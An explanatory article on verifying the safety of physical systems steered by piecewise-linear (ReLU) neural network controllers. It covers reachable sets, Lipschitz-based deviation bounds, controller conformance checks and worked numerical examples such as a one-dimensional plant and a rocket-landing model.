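# Reachability and safety verification of closed-loop systems controlled by piecewise-linear neural networks

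## What does it mean to verify a system steered by a piecewise-linear network?

Neural networks now control physical systems such as cars, drones and power grids. A network takes in measurements of the system and outputs a command, such as a steering angle, a thrust or a voltage. Closed-loop verification uses mathematics and computation to try to prove that a system under such a controller never enters a dangerous state. Feedback makes this hard because each command changes the physical state and the new state becomes the network's next input, so an error too small to matter in one step can grow over many.

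Proof is needed because of where these controllers are used. Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, list autonomous driving, human-robot collaboration and power system control as areas where a failure can cost lives. Engineers test such controllers in simulation, but each simulation follows one path from one starting state, and there are usually infinitely many permitted starting states. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, therefore hold that testing alone cannot provide the guarantees that safety-critical systems need.

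### Plant, controller and loop

Control engineers call the physical system the *plant*. Its condition at a given moment is the *state* x, a list of numbers such as position, speed and heading. A rule f gives the next state from the current state and the control input u:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t))

The *controller* is a function π that picks the input from the state, so u(t) = π(x(t)). Here π is a neural network whose training is over, and its weights stay fixed while the system runs. Substituting the controller into the plant leaves a rule about states only:

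x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t))) = g(x(t))

The function g is the *closed-loop map*, and safety depends on where repeatedly applying g takes the starting states. The simplest plants are linear, with f(x, u) = Ax + Bu for fixed matrices A and B. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) starts from this case and adds bounded noise to the plant and the measurements.

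A real plant moves continuously, while a network needs time to compute. *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems* (Xiang and Johnson, 2018) therefore lets the controller act only at sampling instants. At each instant, the controller takes a measurement, computes one input, and keeps that input constant until the next instant. This is called *sample-and-hold* control, or a zero-order hold in robotics work such as *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026). For a linear plant, the state at the next instant can be computed exactly, because a linear differential equation with a constant input has a closed-form solution. For other plants, the verifier must bound the solution between samples.

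Under the hold, a proof about the sampling instants does not automatically cover the time between them. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, check for aircraft collisions once a second and point out that covering the time in between would require enlarging the initial set.

### Linear regions and local gains

A feedforward network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the values it receives by a weight matrix, adds a bias vector, and applies an activation function to every entry, though the last layer usually has no activation function. The *ReLU*, or rectified linear unit, is the activation function max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A neuron is active when its z is positive and inactive otherwise. *The Geometry of ReLU Networks through the ReLU Transition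 Graph* (2025) uses the term *activation pattern* for the list of every neuron's state, active or inactive, at a given input.

Once the pattern is fixed, nothing nonlinear remains. An active neuron multiplies its z by 1 and an inactive one multiplies it by 0, so the whole network collapses into a single affine function, π(x) = Hx + b. With two hidden layers and weight matrices W₁, W₂ and W₃,

H = W₃ D₂ W₂ D₁ W₁

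where D₁ and D₂ are diagonal matrices of ones and zeros that encode the pattern. The matrix H is the *local gain*. The inputs that share a pattern form a *linear region*, and each neuron contributes one linear inequality to its description, so the region is a polytope: a convex set with flat faces. (Some regions extend to infinity.) The regions tile the input space, and the network's output does not jump at the faces where they meet.

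Definitions of a linear region vary. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) distinguishes six, two of which depend on how the weights represent the function and four only on the function itself. If two neighbouring activation patterns give the same affine function, the first kind of definition counts two regions, while the second may count one. Verification is easier with the pattern-based definition because every region is then convex and running the network once identifies the region that contains an input.

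A network with N hidden neurons could in principle have 2^N regions, one for each activation pattern, but most patterns never occur because later neurons depend on earlier ones. Vincent and Schwager (2022), in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, give N^n as a better empirical estimate for a network with n inputs. They report that even a network of a few hundred neurons can have 100,000 to a million regions within a specified input set.

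Now connect the network to a linear plant. Replacing u by Hx + b gives

x(t+1) = (A + BH) x(t) + Bb

which is the form that Drgoňa, Tuor and Vrabie (2022) derive in *Learning Constrained Adaptive Differentiable Predictive Control Policies with Guarantees*. H and b change from region to region, so the closed loop is *piecewise affine*: one affine rule per linear region. Within a region this is textbook linear control. The difficulty lies in the switching, because a trajectory can cross from one region to another, and a set of states can straddle many regions at once, with different parts of it obeying different matrices. Vincent and Schwager analyse a closed loop for steering an aircraft along a runway from camera images, and it has about 100,000 regions.

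### A one-dimensional example

A system with a single number as its state is enough to show most of what follows. The plant is

x(t+1) = 1.1 x(t) + u(t)

and the controller is a network with two hidden neurons:

u = −0.6 ReLU(x) + 0.4 ReLU(−x)

The initial set is the interval [0.9, 1.1], and the unsafe set is x ≥ 1.5. Without control, the state grows by 10% each step, so a trajectory starting at 1.1 enters the unsafe set on the fourth step. The network has to keep the state out of the unsafe set.

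| | x > 0 | x < 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Active neuron | first | second |
| Network output u | −0.6x | −0.4x |
| Local gain | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| Next state | 1.1x − 0.6x = 0.5x | 1.1x − 0.4x = 0.7x |

The signs in the right-hand column need care. For negative x, ReLU(−x) equals −x, which is positive, so the network pushes the state up towards zero. The closed-loop slope is therefore 0.5 for positive states and 0.7 for negative ones. Of the four activation patterns, "both active" never occurs, and "neither active" occurs only at x = 0.

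A continuous plant under sample-and-hold control can produce the same rule. If the state obeys dx/dt = ln(1.1)·(x + 10u) and the controller holds u for one unit of time, the state at the end is exactly 1.1x + u. With this network, the state moves from one sampled value to the next without reversing direction, so it does not become unsafe between samples.

### One trajectory and all trajectories

The *nominal trajectory* is the single path simulated from a chosen start without any disturbance. From x = 1 it goes 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on towards zero. Shen and Chou list sensing errors, modelling errors and outside disturbances as reasons why a real system departs from this path. They represent the uncertainty at the start by a box of fixed radius around the estimated state. In the example, the box has centre 1 and radius 0.1.

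One way to verify the system is to prove, for each time step, a limit on how far any allowed trajectory can stray from the nominal one. This limit is called a *deviation bound*. It is based on a *Lipschitz constant*, a number L such that two inputs a distance d apart always give outputs at most L times d apart. For a piecewise-affine function, the largest norm among its local matrices is a Lipschitz constant. In the example, this norm is 0.6 for the network and 0.7 for the closed-loop map, so two states 0.1 apart are at most 0.07 apart one step later.

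The other way is to follow the whole set of states at once. The *reachable set* R(t) contains every state that the system can be in at step t, and a recursion defines it:

R(0) = the initial set, R(t+1) = g(R(t))

The set g(R(t)) contains g(x) for every x in R(t). If there are disturbances, it also includes every next state that an allowed disturbance can produce. In the example, the whole interval stays in the region x > 0, so each step halves it. The sets are [0.9, 1.1], [0.45, 0.55], [0.225, 0.275] and [0.1125, 0.1375], and none of them comes near 1.5.

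A proof's *horizon* is the number of steps it covers. Everett and colleagues state the usual requirement for a finite horizon N as a *reach-avoid property*, which requires that R(N) lie inside a goal set and that no R(t) up to step N overlap the set to be avoided at that step. If the goal were to bring x within 0.2 of zero after three steps, the intervals above would prove both the reach and avoid conditions. A pure safety property, like the one in the example, requires only avoidance.

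### What an outer approximation can and cannot prove

Halving an interval is easy, but with thousands of regions and several dimensions, the exact reachable sets become unmanageable. Xiang and Johnson note that nobody can compute them for most classes of system. Over an unlimited horizon, reachability is undecidable in general. Verification tools therefore compute an *outer approximation*, a simpler set that is guaranteed to contain the reachable set.

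Verification tools enclose the reachable states one step at a time. If a set S(t) contains R(t), then any set S(t+1) that encloses g(S(t)) must contain R(t+1), because enlarging the set of starting points cannot remove any end points. Extra states in S(t) can add extra states to S(t+1), so the sets may grow, but they still contain every reachable state.

If the outer approximation does not intersect the unsafe set at any step of the horizon, the system is safe over that horizon, because the outer approximation contains every reachable state.

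The converse fails, as the example shows. Suppose a crude analysis establishes only that the network's output lies between −0.7 and 0.4 on the initial set. This bound is correct but loose, since the actual outputs run from −0.66 to −0.54. Over the same states 1.1x runs from 0.99 to 1.21, so the computed interval for the next state is [0.29, 1.61]. That interval overlaps the unsafe set, although the true reachable set is [0.45, 0.55]. Now replace the network with a controller that always outputs 0.4. The same bounds on u hold and give the same interval, but this system does reach an unsafe state, since it moves from 1.1 to 1.61. The same outer approximation fits both a safe system and an unsafe one, so its overlap with the unsafe set doesn't show which of the two we have.

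Xiang and Johnson's algorithm therefore returns either SAFE or UNCERTAIN. Proving a system unsafe requires an actual trajectory that ends in the unsafe set. Searching for one is called *falsification*. In *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) treat this as a separate and easier problem because the search need not cover every starting state. A search that finds no such trajectory doesn't prove the system safe. The verifier that Li and colleagues describe returns a status of verified, falsified or unknown.

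Much of the research in this field aims to shrink the "unknown" category. The key quantity is *conservativeness*, meaning how much larger a proved bound or set is than the true one. A tighter set takes more computation but, as Everett and colleagues observe, makes verification less likely to fail on a system that meets its specification.

### Why checking the network alone is not enough

Much of the work on verifying neural networks considers the network alone, without a plant. Kochdumper and colleagues call this open-loop verification, which means proving a property of the outputs for a given set of inputs, for instance that a certain amount of noise on an image does not change a classifier's answer. In closed-loop verification, the network's input set is the current reachable set, which depends on all of the network's earlier outputs, so a tool has to recompute the set of possible control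 inputs in every control cycle.

A correct proof about the network does not guarantee that the closed-loop system is safe. In the example, it is easy to prove that the network's output is negative for every positive state, so the controller always pushes positive states back towards zero. If the plant changes to x(t+1) = 1.7x(t) + u(t) and the network stays the same, this property still holds. But the output is now too small to stop positive states from growing, because the closed-loop slope for them is 1.7 − 0.6 = 1.1. A trajectory that starts at 1.1 enters the unsafe set on the fourth step.

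The same gap has appeared in a design for real aircraft. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and an early prototype compressed its very large lookup table into 45 ReLU networks, each with six layers of 50 neurons. The networks choose among five advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right. Bak and Tran note that most verification work on these networks concerned open-loop properties, such as that the system commands a turn when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. They analysed the closed loop instead, under the generous assumptions of perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. Their method usually took less than a minute to find starting states that lead to a near mid-air collision, and replaying those starts on the original networks confirmed the result. In one case,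 the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the system turned it back in. The failure arises from a series of advisories and the motion between them, which a property of a single network output does not describe.

Random testing would probably have missed some of these cases. Bak and Tran also ran a hundred batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters in which the two aircraft start at different altitudes and converge. The batches averaged 0.07 collisions each, so more than ninety contained no collision.

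## How far can a trajectory drift from its nominal path?

A deviation bound lets a single simulation account for every allowed trajectory around it. Computing the bound involves finding how far two nearby states can separate in one step, then repeating the calculation for each further step.

### Deriving the bound

Take the linear plant and add a disturbance w(t), such as a gust of wind, whose size never exceeds a known number w_max:

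x(t+1) = A x(t) + B π(x(t)) + w(t)

The nominal trajectory x̄(t) follows the same rule without the disturbance:

x̄(t+1) = A x̄(t) + B π(x̄(t))

Subtracting the nominal step from the real one leaves

x(t+1) − x̄(t+1) = A (x(t) − x̄(t)) + B (π(x(t)) − π(x̄(t))) + w(t)

The distance between the two states is e(t) = ‖x(t) − x̄(t)‖. The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the length of a vector. For a matrix, ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector.

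The triangle inequality limits the length of a sum to the sum of the lengths, so each term on the right needs only its own bound. The first is at most ‖A‖e(t). In the second, the two network outputs differ by at most L e(t), where L is the network's Lipschitz constant, and B stretches that difference by at most ‖B‖. The disturbance adds at most w_max. Together these give

e(t+1) ≤ q e(t) + w_max, with q = ‖A‖ + ‖B‖L

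The number q is the growth factor. Using the inequality twice gives e(2) ≤ q² e(0) + w_max(1 + q), which suggests the general pattern

e(t) ≤ q^t e(0) + w_max (1 + q + … + q^(t−1))

The proof is by induction. At t = 0 the sum in brackets is empty and the claim reads e(0) ≤ e(0). Now suppose the claim holds at step t. Since q is not negative, multiplying both sides by q preserves the inequality, and adding w_max gives

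e(t+1) ≤ q e(t) + w_max ≤ q^(t+1) e(0) + w_max (1 + q + … + q^t)

which is the claim at step t+1. The bracket is a geometric sum, so for q ≠ 1 the bound becomes

e(t) ≤ q^t e(0) + w_max (1 − q^t)/(1 − q)

For q = 1 the fraction would be 0/0. The bracket is then a sum of t ones, so the bound is e(t) ≤ e(0) + t·w_max.

If the growth factor q is below 1, the starting error dies out and the bound approaches w_max/(1 − q) as the horizon grows. If q is above 1, both terms of the bound grow exponentially.

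The smallest Lipschitz constant of a large network is hard to compute, but the proof also holds for any larger L. The formula for the local gain, H = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁, gives an upper bound that is quick to compute. The 0–1 matrices D₁ and D₂ cannot lengthen a vector, so ‖W₃‖·‖W₂‖·‖W₁‖ is a valid L, though usually larger than necessary. For the two-neuron network of the running example, the product of layer norms is 1.0 if the norm is the largest absolute entry of a vector, whereas the smallest valid L is 0.6.

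### The bound in the running example

In the running example, A = 1.1, B = 1 and L = 0.6, so q = 1.7. The starting deviation is at most 0.1, and there is no disturbance for now.

| Step | Bound, q = 1.7 | Bound from closed-loop slope 0.7 | Largest actual deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.170 | 0.070 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.289 | 0.049 | 0.025 |
| 3 | 0.491 | 0.034 | 0.013 |
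| 4 | 0.835 | 0.024 | 0.006 |
| 5 | 1.420 | 0.017 | 0.003 |

After five steps the bound has grown to 1.42, but the true error is at most 0.017 because the slope of the closed-loop map never exceeds 0.7. From this start, the error is even smaller because every trajectory stays positive, where the slope is 0.5, so the bound is about 450 times the actual error.

The bound is loose because the triangle inequality adds the sizes of the plant's and network's effects even when they have opposite signs. For positive states, the plant multiplies the gap between two trajectories by 1.1 and the network subtracts 0.6 times the original gap, leaving half of it. The inequality instead gives a factor of 1.1 + 0.6 = 1.7.

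This bound cannot be tightened if the proof uses only ‖A‖, ‖B‖ and L. A badly trained network that outputs u = +0.6x also has a Lipschitz constant of 0.6, but it pushes states away from zero, and gaps between its trajectories grow by a factor of 1.7 per step. Any bound that uses only those three numbers must hold for both networks. A tighter growth factor requires more information, such as the sign of the local gain.

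A disturbance widens the gap between the bound and the actual drift. With w_max = 0.01, the formula adds 0.01 × (1.7⁵ − 1)/0.7, or about 0.19, to the five-step bound, but such disturbances can actually add at most about 0.019 to the drift by then.

### When the Lipschitz constant holds only on a region

So far L has applied to every pair of states. Such a constant can be hard to find or far too large, as Liu, Ma and Chen (2025) note for nonlinear plants in *Model Predictive Control with High-Probability Safety Guarantee for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems*. One remedy they mention is to add a feedback term and bound the Lipschitz constant only on certain subsets of the state space. A local constant gives a smaller q but adds an easily skipped step to the proof.

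Suppose L is valid only for pairs of states inside a region X. The step from t to t+1 applies L to x(t) and x̄(t), so both states must lie in X. The induction therefore has to show at each step that the deviation is at most some number b(t) and that every state within b(t) of x̄(t) lies in X. A computer can check the second claim at each step, because the simulation gives x̄(t) and the recursion gives b(t).

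If the check fails at step t, the bound b(t) still holds because it depends on the conditions at step t−1. But the recursion cannot continue with the same L.

The running example shows what happens if one ignores this. The closed-loop slope is 0.5 for x ≥ 0, so 0.5 is a valid growth factor when X is the set of non-negative states. With w_max = 0.01, the nominal state at step 5 is 0.03125 and the bound is 0.0225, so the whole interval around the nominal state is still positive. At step 6 the nominal state is 0.0156 and the bound is 0.0213, so the interval now includes negative states. Continuing with 0.5 would give a bound of 0.0206 at step 7, which is too small, because a trajectory that starts at 0.9 and receives the disturbance −0.01 at every step is 0.0218 from the nominal state by then. Switching to 0.7, which is valid everywhere, gives a correct bound of 0.0249.

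If L is the largest norm among the local gains in X, the argument also requires the straight line between the two states to lie in X, because it involves adding up the changes in the network's output along that line. This holds whenever X is convex.

Published results differ in how they deal with confinement. Santa Cruz, Ferlez and Shoukry (2021), in *Safe-by-Repair*, alter a few parameters of a ReLU controller to correct one unsafe behaviour, and they need to show that trajectories from a verified set remain safe afterwards. They bound the distance from the starting state instead of from a nominal trajectory, but a geometric sum appears again:

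‖x(T) − x(0)‖ ≤ β (1 + L + … + L^T)

Here β bounds the length of the first step, and L is a constant for the whole closed loop. Santa Cruz and colleagues assume that all trajectories stay in a bounded workspace, whose size appears in the formula for β. Anyone who uses the result has to justify this assumption separately. An older work on learned controllers, *Identification of nonlinear controllers from data* (2013), instead uses the assumptions of its stability theorem to derive a bounded set for the deviations.

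### Sensor noise and random disturbances

Real controllers read sensors, and a sensor error reaches the plant through the network. Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, derive a recursion that includes this effect and also covers nonlinear plants, provided that the plant, the sensor and the network all have known Lipschitz constants. For a linear plant whose sensor reports the state plus an error of at most s, the same reasoning gives

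e(t+1) ≤ q e(t) + ‖B‖L s + w_max

In the running example, a sensor error of 0.01 adds 0.006 to the bound at each step. Cleaveland and colleagues compare two noisy systems, whereas this derivation compares a noisy system with a noise-free one, so their noise terms are twice as large.

Cleaveland and colleagues describe the bound as potentially conservative and note that it grows with time. As an alternative, they use *incremental input-to-state stability*, which means that the distance between two trajectories from the same start depends only on how much their disturbances differ, not on how much time has passed. Every stable linear system has this property. For a neural network controller, someone has to prove it or train the network to have it, and they concede that the assumption may seem stringent.

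Some disturbances, such as Gaussian noise, can be arbitrarily large, so they have no finite w_max. For these, Liu and colleagues use a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ for the entire trajectory. The bound grows roughly in proportion to √log(1/δ), so raising the certainty from 99% to 99.99% increases it only modestly. As in the derivation above, it takes one form for growth factors below 1 and another for growth factors of 1 or more.

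Their growth factor contains no contribution from the controller because of how they define the nominal path. The controller computes an input from the real state and applies that same input to both the real system and the noise-free model. For a linear plant, the two B terms cancel when the nominal state is subtracted from the real one, which leaves e(t+1) ≤ ‖A‖e(t) + ‖w(t)‖. In the running example, the factor would be 1.1 instead of 1.7.

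The nominal path now depends on what the real system does, so it cannot be simulated in advance. Liu and colleagues can accept this because their controller solves an optimisation problem at every step and steers the nominal path as the system runs. When a system controlled by a fixed-weight network is compared with a simulation run beforehand, the network receives different inputs in the real system and the simulation, so L has to stay in the growth factor.

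### Replacing the controller

Engineers often retrain a network when new data arrive, and repeating a full safety proof for every version takes a lot of computation. In *Approximate Conformance Checking for Closed-Loop Systems With Neural Network Controllers*, Habeeb, Gupta and Prabhakar (2024) ask how far the trajectory under a new controller π₂ can drift from the trajectory under the old controller π₁ when both start from the same state. If this distance is small enough, the safety proof for π₁ also applies to π₂.

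The obvious way to compare two networks is to give them the same input. They are *ε-close* if, for every input, their outputs differ by at most ε. Many methods can check this. For example, in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) directly analyse the difference between a network and its pruned version, and aim for guarantees that cover large parts of the input space.

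In a feedback loop, however, the two controllers receive equal inputs only at the first step. Their first outputs differ slightly, so the next states differ too, and ε-closeness does not bound the difference between the two networks' outputs when their inputs differ. For example, the controllers u = sx and u = sx + 0.01 are 0.01-close for every s. With the plant x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + u(t), their states are 0.01 apart after one step and, for positive s, 0.01 × (2.1 + s) apart after two. This gap is 1.02 for s = 100 and grows without limit as s increases.

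Habeeb and colleagues therefore define a stronger property. Two controllers are *(L, ε)-conformant* on a set of states if every pair of states x₁ and x₂ in that set satisfies

‖π₁(x₁) − π₂(x₂)‖ ≤ L‖x₁ − x₂‖ + ε

Setting x₁ = x₂ recovers ε-closeness. The extra term allows for the gap that has already opened between the two systems. Their Theorem 1 then states that for a linear plant without disturbance, two executions from the same starting state satisfy

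‖x₁(t) − x₂(t)‖ ≤ ‖B‖ε (1 − q^t)/(1 − q), with q = ‖A‖ + ‖B‖L

and that for q = 1 the bound is ‖B‖ε t. The proof is the induction above with e(0) = 0 and with ‖B‖ε in place of w_max. Replacing a controller thus has the same effect on the bound as a small disturbance at every step. If the new system also starts slightly off and suffers real disturbances, the contributions add up:

e(t+1) ≤ q e(t) + ‖B‖ε + w_max

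A certificate of ε-closeness is still useful when one of the two networks, say π₁, has a known Lipschitz constant L₁. The outputs π₁(x₁) and π₁(x₂) differ by at most L₁‖x₁ − x₂‖, and π₁(x₂) and π₂(x₂) differ by at most ε. By the triangle inequality, the two networks are therefore (L₁, ε)-conformant, without a separate analysis of how π₂ responds to input changes.

### Checking conformance with a merged network

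The definition covers infinitely many pairs of states. Habeeb and colleagues turn it into a question about a single larger network, which existing verifiers can answer. The merged network takes both x₁ and x₂ as input, runs the two controllers side by side, and outputs two numbers:

δ = ‖x₁ − x₂‖ and γ = ‖π₁(x₁) − π₂(x₂)‖

Distance here is the sum of the absolute differences between entries. Two small ReLU layers can compute it exactly because |a| = ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a). The usual Euclidean distance contains squares and a square root, which no ReLU network can reproduce exactly.

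If the two controllers have different depths, the construction lengthens the shallower one with layers that copy their input. These layers don't change its result, because a hidden ReLU layer's outputs are never negative, so another ReLU leaves them unchanged. Similar layers carry δ to the output.

The controllers conform if no reachable output satisfies γ ≥ Lδ + ε. Habeeb and colleagues check this with nnenum, an existing verifier for ReLU networks. It either shows that no such output exists or reports that a pair of states violates the condition. The check does not involve the plant, so one successful run supports a deviation bound for any number of steps. However, the merged network has twice as many inputs as either controller and contains all the neurons of both.

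The same-input version reduces to reachability in a similar way. In the doctoral thesis *Reasoning about Safety of Camera-Based Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Habeeb compares several verifiers on this version and identifies some that suit it particularly well.

### The rocket-landing experiment

Habeeb and colleagues tested the method on a simple model of a landing rocket. The state consists of the height p and the downward velocity v, and the network chooses the thrust u:

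p(t+1) = p(t) − 0.001 v(t), v(t+1) = v(t) − 0.1 u(t)

They trained five networks by reinforcement learning, with two to six hidden layers of 100 to 500 neurons each, and checked every pair for conformance over heights from 0 to 60 and velocities from 0 to 40. When a pair was not conformant, nnenum usually found a violation within seconds. Proving conformance took longer, and the time rose with the size of the merged network but changed little with L and ε. For eight pairs of much smaller networks from an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, each with five hidden layers of 20 neurons, every check finished within a second.

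To compare the theoretical bound with real deviations, pairs of networks were simulated from height 60 and velocity 40, with L = 1 and ε = 2. The simulations covered the rocket and a second plant in which the two diagonal entries of A are 0.8 instead of 1. The second plant is not a realistic rocket, since its height shrinks by a fifth at every step whatever the velocity, but it was included to provide a case with q below 1.

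| | Rocket | Modified plant |
|---|---|---|
| ‖A‖ | 1.001 | 0.801 |
| ‖B‖ | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| q for L = 1 | 1.101 | 0.901 |
| Bound after 10 steps | 3.20 | 1.3079 |
| Measured deviation | below the bound for every pair | below the bound for every pair, by a smaller margin |

Habeeb and colleagues describe the gap between the theoretical bound and the measured drift as large, especially for the rocket. Part of the gap arises because the bound covers every starting state and every pair of networks with the same L and ε, while the measurement covers one start and a handful of pairs. The rest comes from the bound's conservativeness, which grows quickly. By the same formula, the rocket's bound exceeds 100 at step 41 and reaches about 30,000 at step 100. No two states in the box are more than 100 apart, so the bound is useless from step 41 onward. For the modified plant, the bound never exceeds 2.03.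 Ten steps is also a short horizon for the rocket, since at a falling velocity of 40 it loses only 0.4 of its 60 units of height in that time.

The theorem applies only while both executions remain in the box on which the networks are conformant. The simulation starts at a corner of that box, and for the rocket, a negative thrust command at the first step would push the velocity above 40 and out of the box. The training runs began at velocities between 40 and 55, so the check covers only the lower edge of the starting velocities used in training.

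The same pair of networks can be conformant for many combinations of L and ε, and the choice affects the bound. A smaller L reduces the growth factor but usually requires a larger ε. A further experiment perturbed the weights of a tiny network by 0.0001 and used a plant with ‖A‖ = 0.5 and ‖B‖ = 0.4. Of the several combinations tested, the one with the smallest L gave the tightest bound.

For the rocket no choice of L helps enough, because ‖A‖ alone is already above 1. *Generalizable Optimal Control with Transformers* (2026) avoids this obstacle in a related setting, where a transformer (another kind of neural network) approximates an optimal controller. The deviation z(t) from the optimal trajectory obeys

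z(t+1) = A_cl z(t) + B e(t)

where e(t) is now the error in the control input and A_cl is the plant matrix with the optimal feedback already included. The plant and the original controller thus enter as one matrix, and their effects can cancel.

The proof also replaces the norm with a weighted measure of size, zᵀPz, where the matrix P satisfies A_clᵀ P A_cl = P − I. Under this measure, each step multiplies the deviation by a factor below 1 and adds a constant, so the deviation stays bounded for all time. Such a P exists for every stable A_cl, even one whose norm exceeds 1. But a piecewise-linear controller has a different closed-loop matrix in each linear region, and a single P that works for all of them may not exist.

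## When does a bound on the drift prove that unsafe states are avoided?

If b(t) is a deviation bound, every allowed trajectory is within b(t) of the nominal state x̄(t) at step t. The system is therefore safe at step t if x̄(t) is further than b(t) from the unsafe set. If this condition holds at every step from 0 to N, it proves safety over a horizon of N steps.

Together the balls form a tube around the nominal path. The tube is an outer approximation, so if it touches the unsafe set, the system may or may not reach an unsafe state.

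### The margin test

Many unsafe sets have a flat boundary, such as a minimum altitude or a maximum speed. Such a set is a half-space cᵀx ≥ d, where the vector c gives the direction of danger and the number d gives the limit. For any state x in the ball,

cᵀx = cᵀx̄ + cᵀ(x − x̄) ≤ cᵀx̄ + ‖c‖\* b

Here ‖c‖\* is the *dual norm* of c, the largest value of cᵀv over all vectors v of length at most 1. The system is safe at step t if

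cᵀx̄(t) + ‖c‖\* b(t) < d

‖c‖\* must be the dual of the norm that b(t) bounds. If b(t) bounds the Euclidean norm of the deviation, ‖c‖\* is the Euclidean norm of c, because that norm is its own dual. If b(t) bounds the largest absolute entry of the deviation, ‖c‖\* is the sum of the absolute entries of c. For c = (1, 1), ‖c‖\* is about 1.41 in the first case and 2 in the second, because a square extends further along its diagonal than a disc whose diameter equals the square's side.

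If the unsafe set is a polytope, the system is safe at a given step when the ball misses at least one of the half-spaces whose intersection forms the polytope. If the safe set is a polytope, the ball must lie inside every half-space that defines it.

Inserting the formula for b(t) and solving for the starting deviation shows how large an initial ball one simulation can certify. The starting deviation e(0) must be smaller than

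[(d − cᵀx̄(t))/‖c‖\* − w_max(1 + q + … + q^(t−1))] / q^t

for every t up to N. If this number is zero or negative at some step, the disturbance alone uses up the margin and the test fails even for a perfectly known start.

In the running example, the unsafe set is x ≥ 1.5, so c = 1 and d = 1.5. With q = 1.7, a starting deviation of 0.1 and no disturbance, the test gives these results:

| Step | Nominal state | Upper limit on the state | Start error must be below |
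|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.100 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.670 | 0.588 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.539 | 0.433 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.616 | 0.280 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.898 | 0.172 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 1.451 | 0.103 |
| 6 | 0.016 | 2.429 | 0.061 |

The certificate holds through step 5 and fails at step 6. No true state exceeds 1.1, and every trajectory is below 0.02 by step 6.

The same calculation handles limits on the control input, since the input can differ from its nominal value by at most L times the deviation of the state. Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022), in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, use it for a controller that outputs zero at the origin. For linear limits of the form Dx + Eu ≤ d, every state within

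r = min over i of dᵢ / (‖Dᵢ‖ + ‖Eᵢ‖L)

of the origin respects them all, where Dᵢ and Eᵢ are the rows of D and E. They apply the formula to a controller for a power converter and call the resulting region very conservative, which they attribute to the Lipschitz bound.

### Covering a large initial set

A single tube may be too wide to certify the whole initial set. One remedy is to cut the set into smaller pieces and simulate a nominal trajectory from the centre of each. In the running example, two runs starting at 0.95 and 1.05, each covering a radius of 0.05, certify the interval [0.9, 1.1] through step 6.

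The number of runs grows quickly with the horizon. At step 20 the largest certifiable radius is about 0.000037, so covering the same interval takes about 2,710 runs, which is still a trivial amount of computing.

Six independent copies of the example form one system with a six-dimensional state. The growth factor is still 1.7 if the norm is the largest absolute entry. The initial set is a six-dimensional box, so a grid of starting points needs the one-dimensional number of runs raised to the sixth power. Six steps take 2⁶ = 64 runs, but twenty steps take 2,710⁶, or about 4 × 10²⁰. Each additional step multiplies the count by roughly 1.7⁶ ≈ 24. Covering the initial set with Euclidean balls of the same radius takes at least 12 times as many runs, because balls fill space less efficiently than boxes.

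Faster computers extend the horizon by only a few steps. With a growth factor below 1, the certifiable radius would not have to shrink as the horizon grows, so it is better to look for a smaller factor before turning to faster computers.

### One matrix for plant and controller

The factor q = ‖A‖ + ‖B‖L bounds the plant and control terms separately, so it does not account for the control counteracting the plant. Combining the terms before taking a norm gives a tighter factor.

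Draw the straight line segment from x̄ to x. It crosses a finite number of linear regions, and since each region is convex, the segment passes through it in one unbroken piece. Let Hᵢ be the local gain in the i-th region on the way and let λᵢ be the fraction of the segment that lies there. Along that piece, the closed-loop map changes by λᵢ(A + BHᵢ)(x − x̄). The map does not jump where regions meet, so the changes add up to the total:

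g(x) − g(x̄) = [λ₁(A + BH₁) + … + λₘ(A + BHₘ)] (x − x̄)

The fractions sum to 1, so the matrix in square brackets is a weighted average. Its norm cannot exceed the largest norm among the matrices that it averages, and therefore

‖g(x) − g(x̄)‖ ≤ ρ ‖x − x̄‖, with ρ = the largest ‖A + BHᵢ‖ along the segment

In the running example, take x̄ = 0.3 and x = −0.1. The closed-loop slope is 0.5 on three quarters of the segment between them and 0.7 on the other quarter, so it averages 0.55. The next states are 0.15 and −0.07, and the distance between them is 0.22, which is 0.55 times the original distance of 0.4.

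The largest value over all regions of the example is ρ = 0.7. Replacing q by 0.7 lowers the upper limit at step 6 from 2.429 to 0.027, and the test passes at every step. The test also certifies any starting deviation below 0.5 around the nominal start, for any horizon. No method could raise this limit, because a deviation of 0.5 allows the system to start at 1.5, which is already unsafe. A single run also covers the six-dimensional box that previously needed 4 × 10²⁰ runs.

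The combined factor is never larger than the old one, because ‖A + BH‖ ≤ ‖A‖ + ‖B‖‖H‖. *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers* (Fabiani and Goulart, 2021) uses the fact that the Lipschitz constant of a piecewise-affine map equals its largest regional gain. For the closed-loop map, the largest ‖A + BH‖ over all regions is therefore the smallest factor that holds for every pair of states in the chosen norm.

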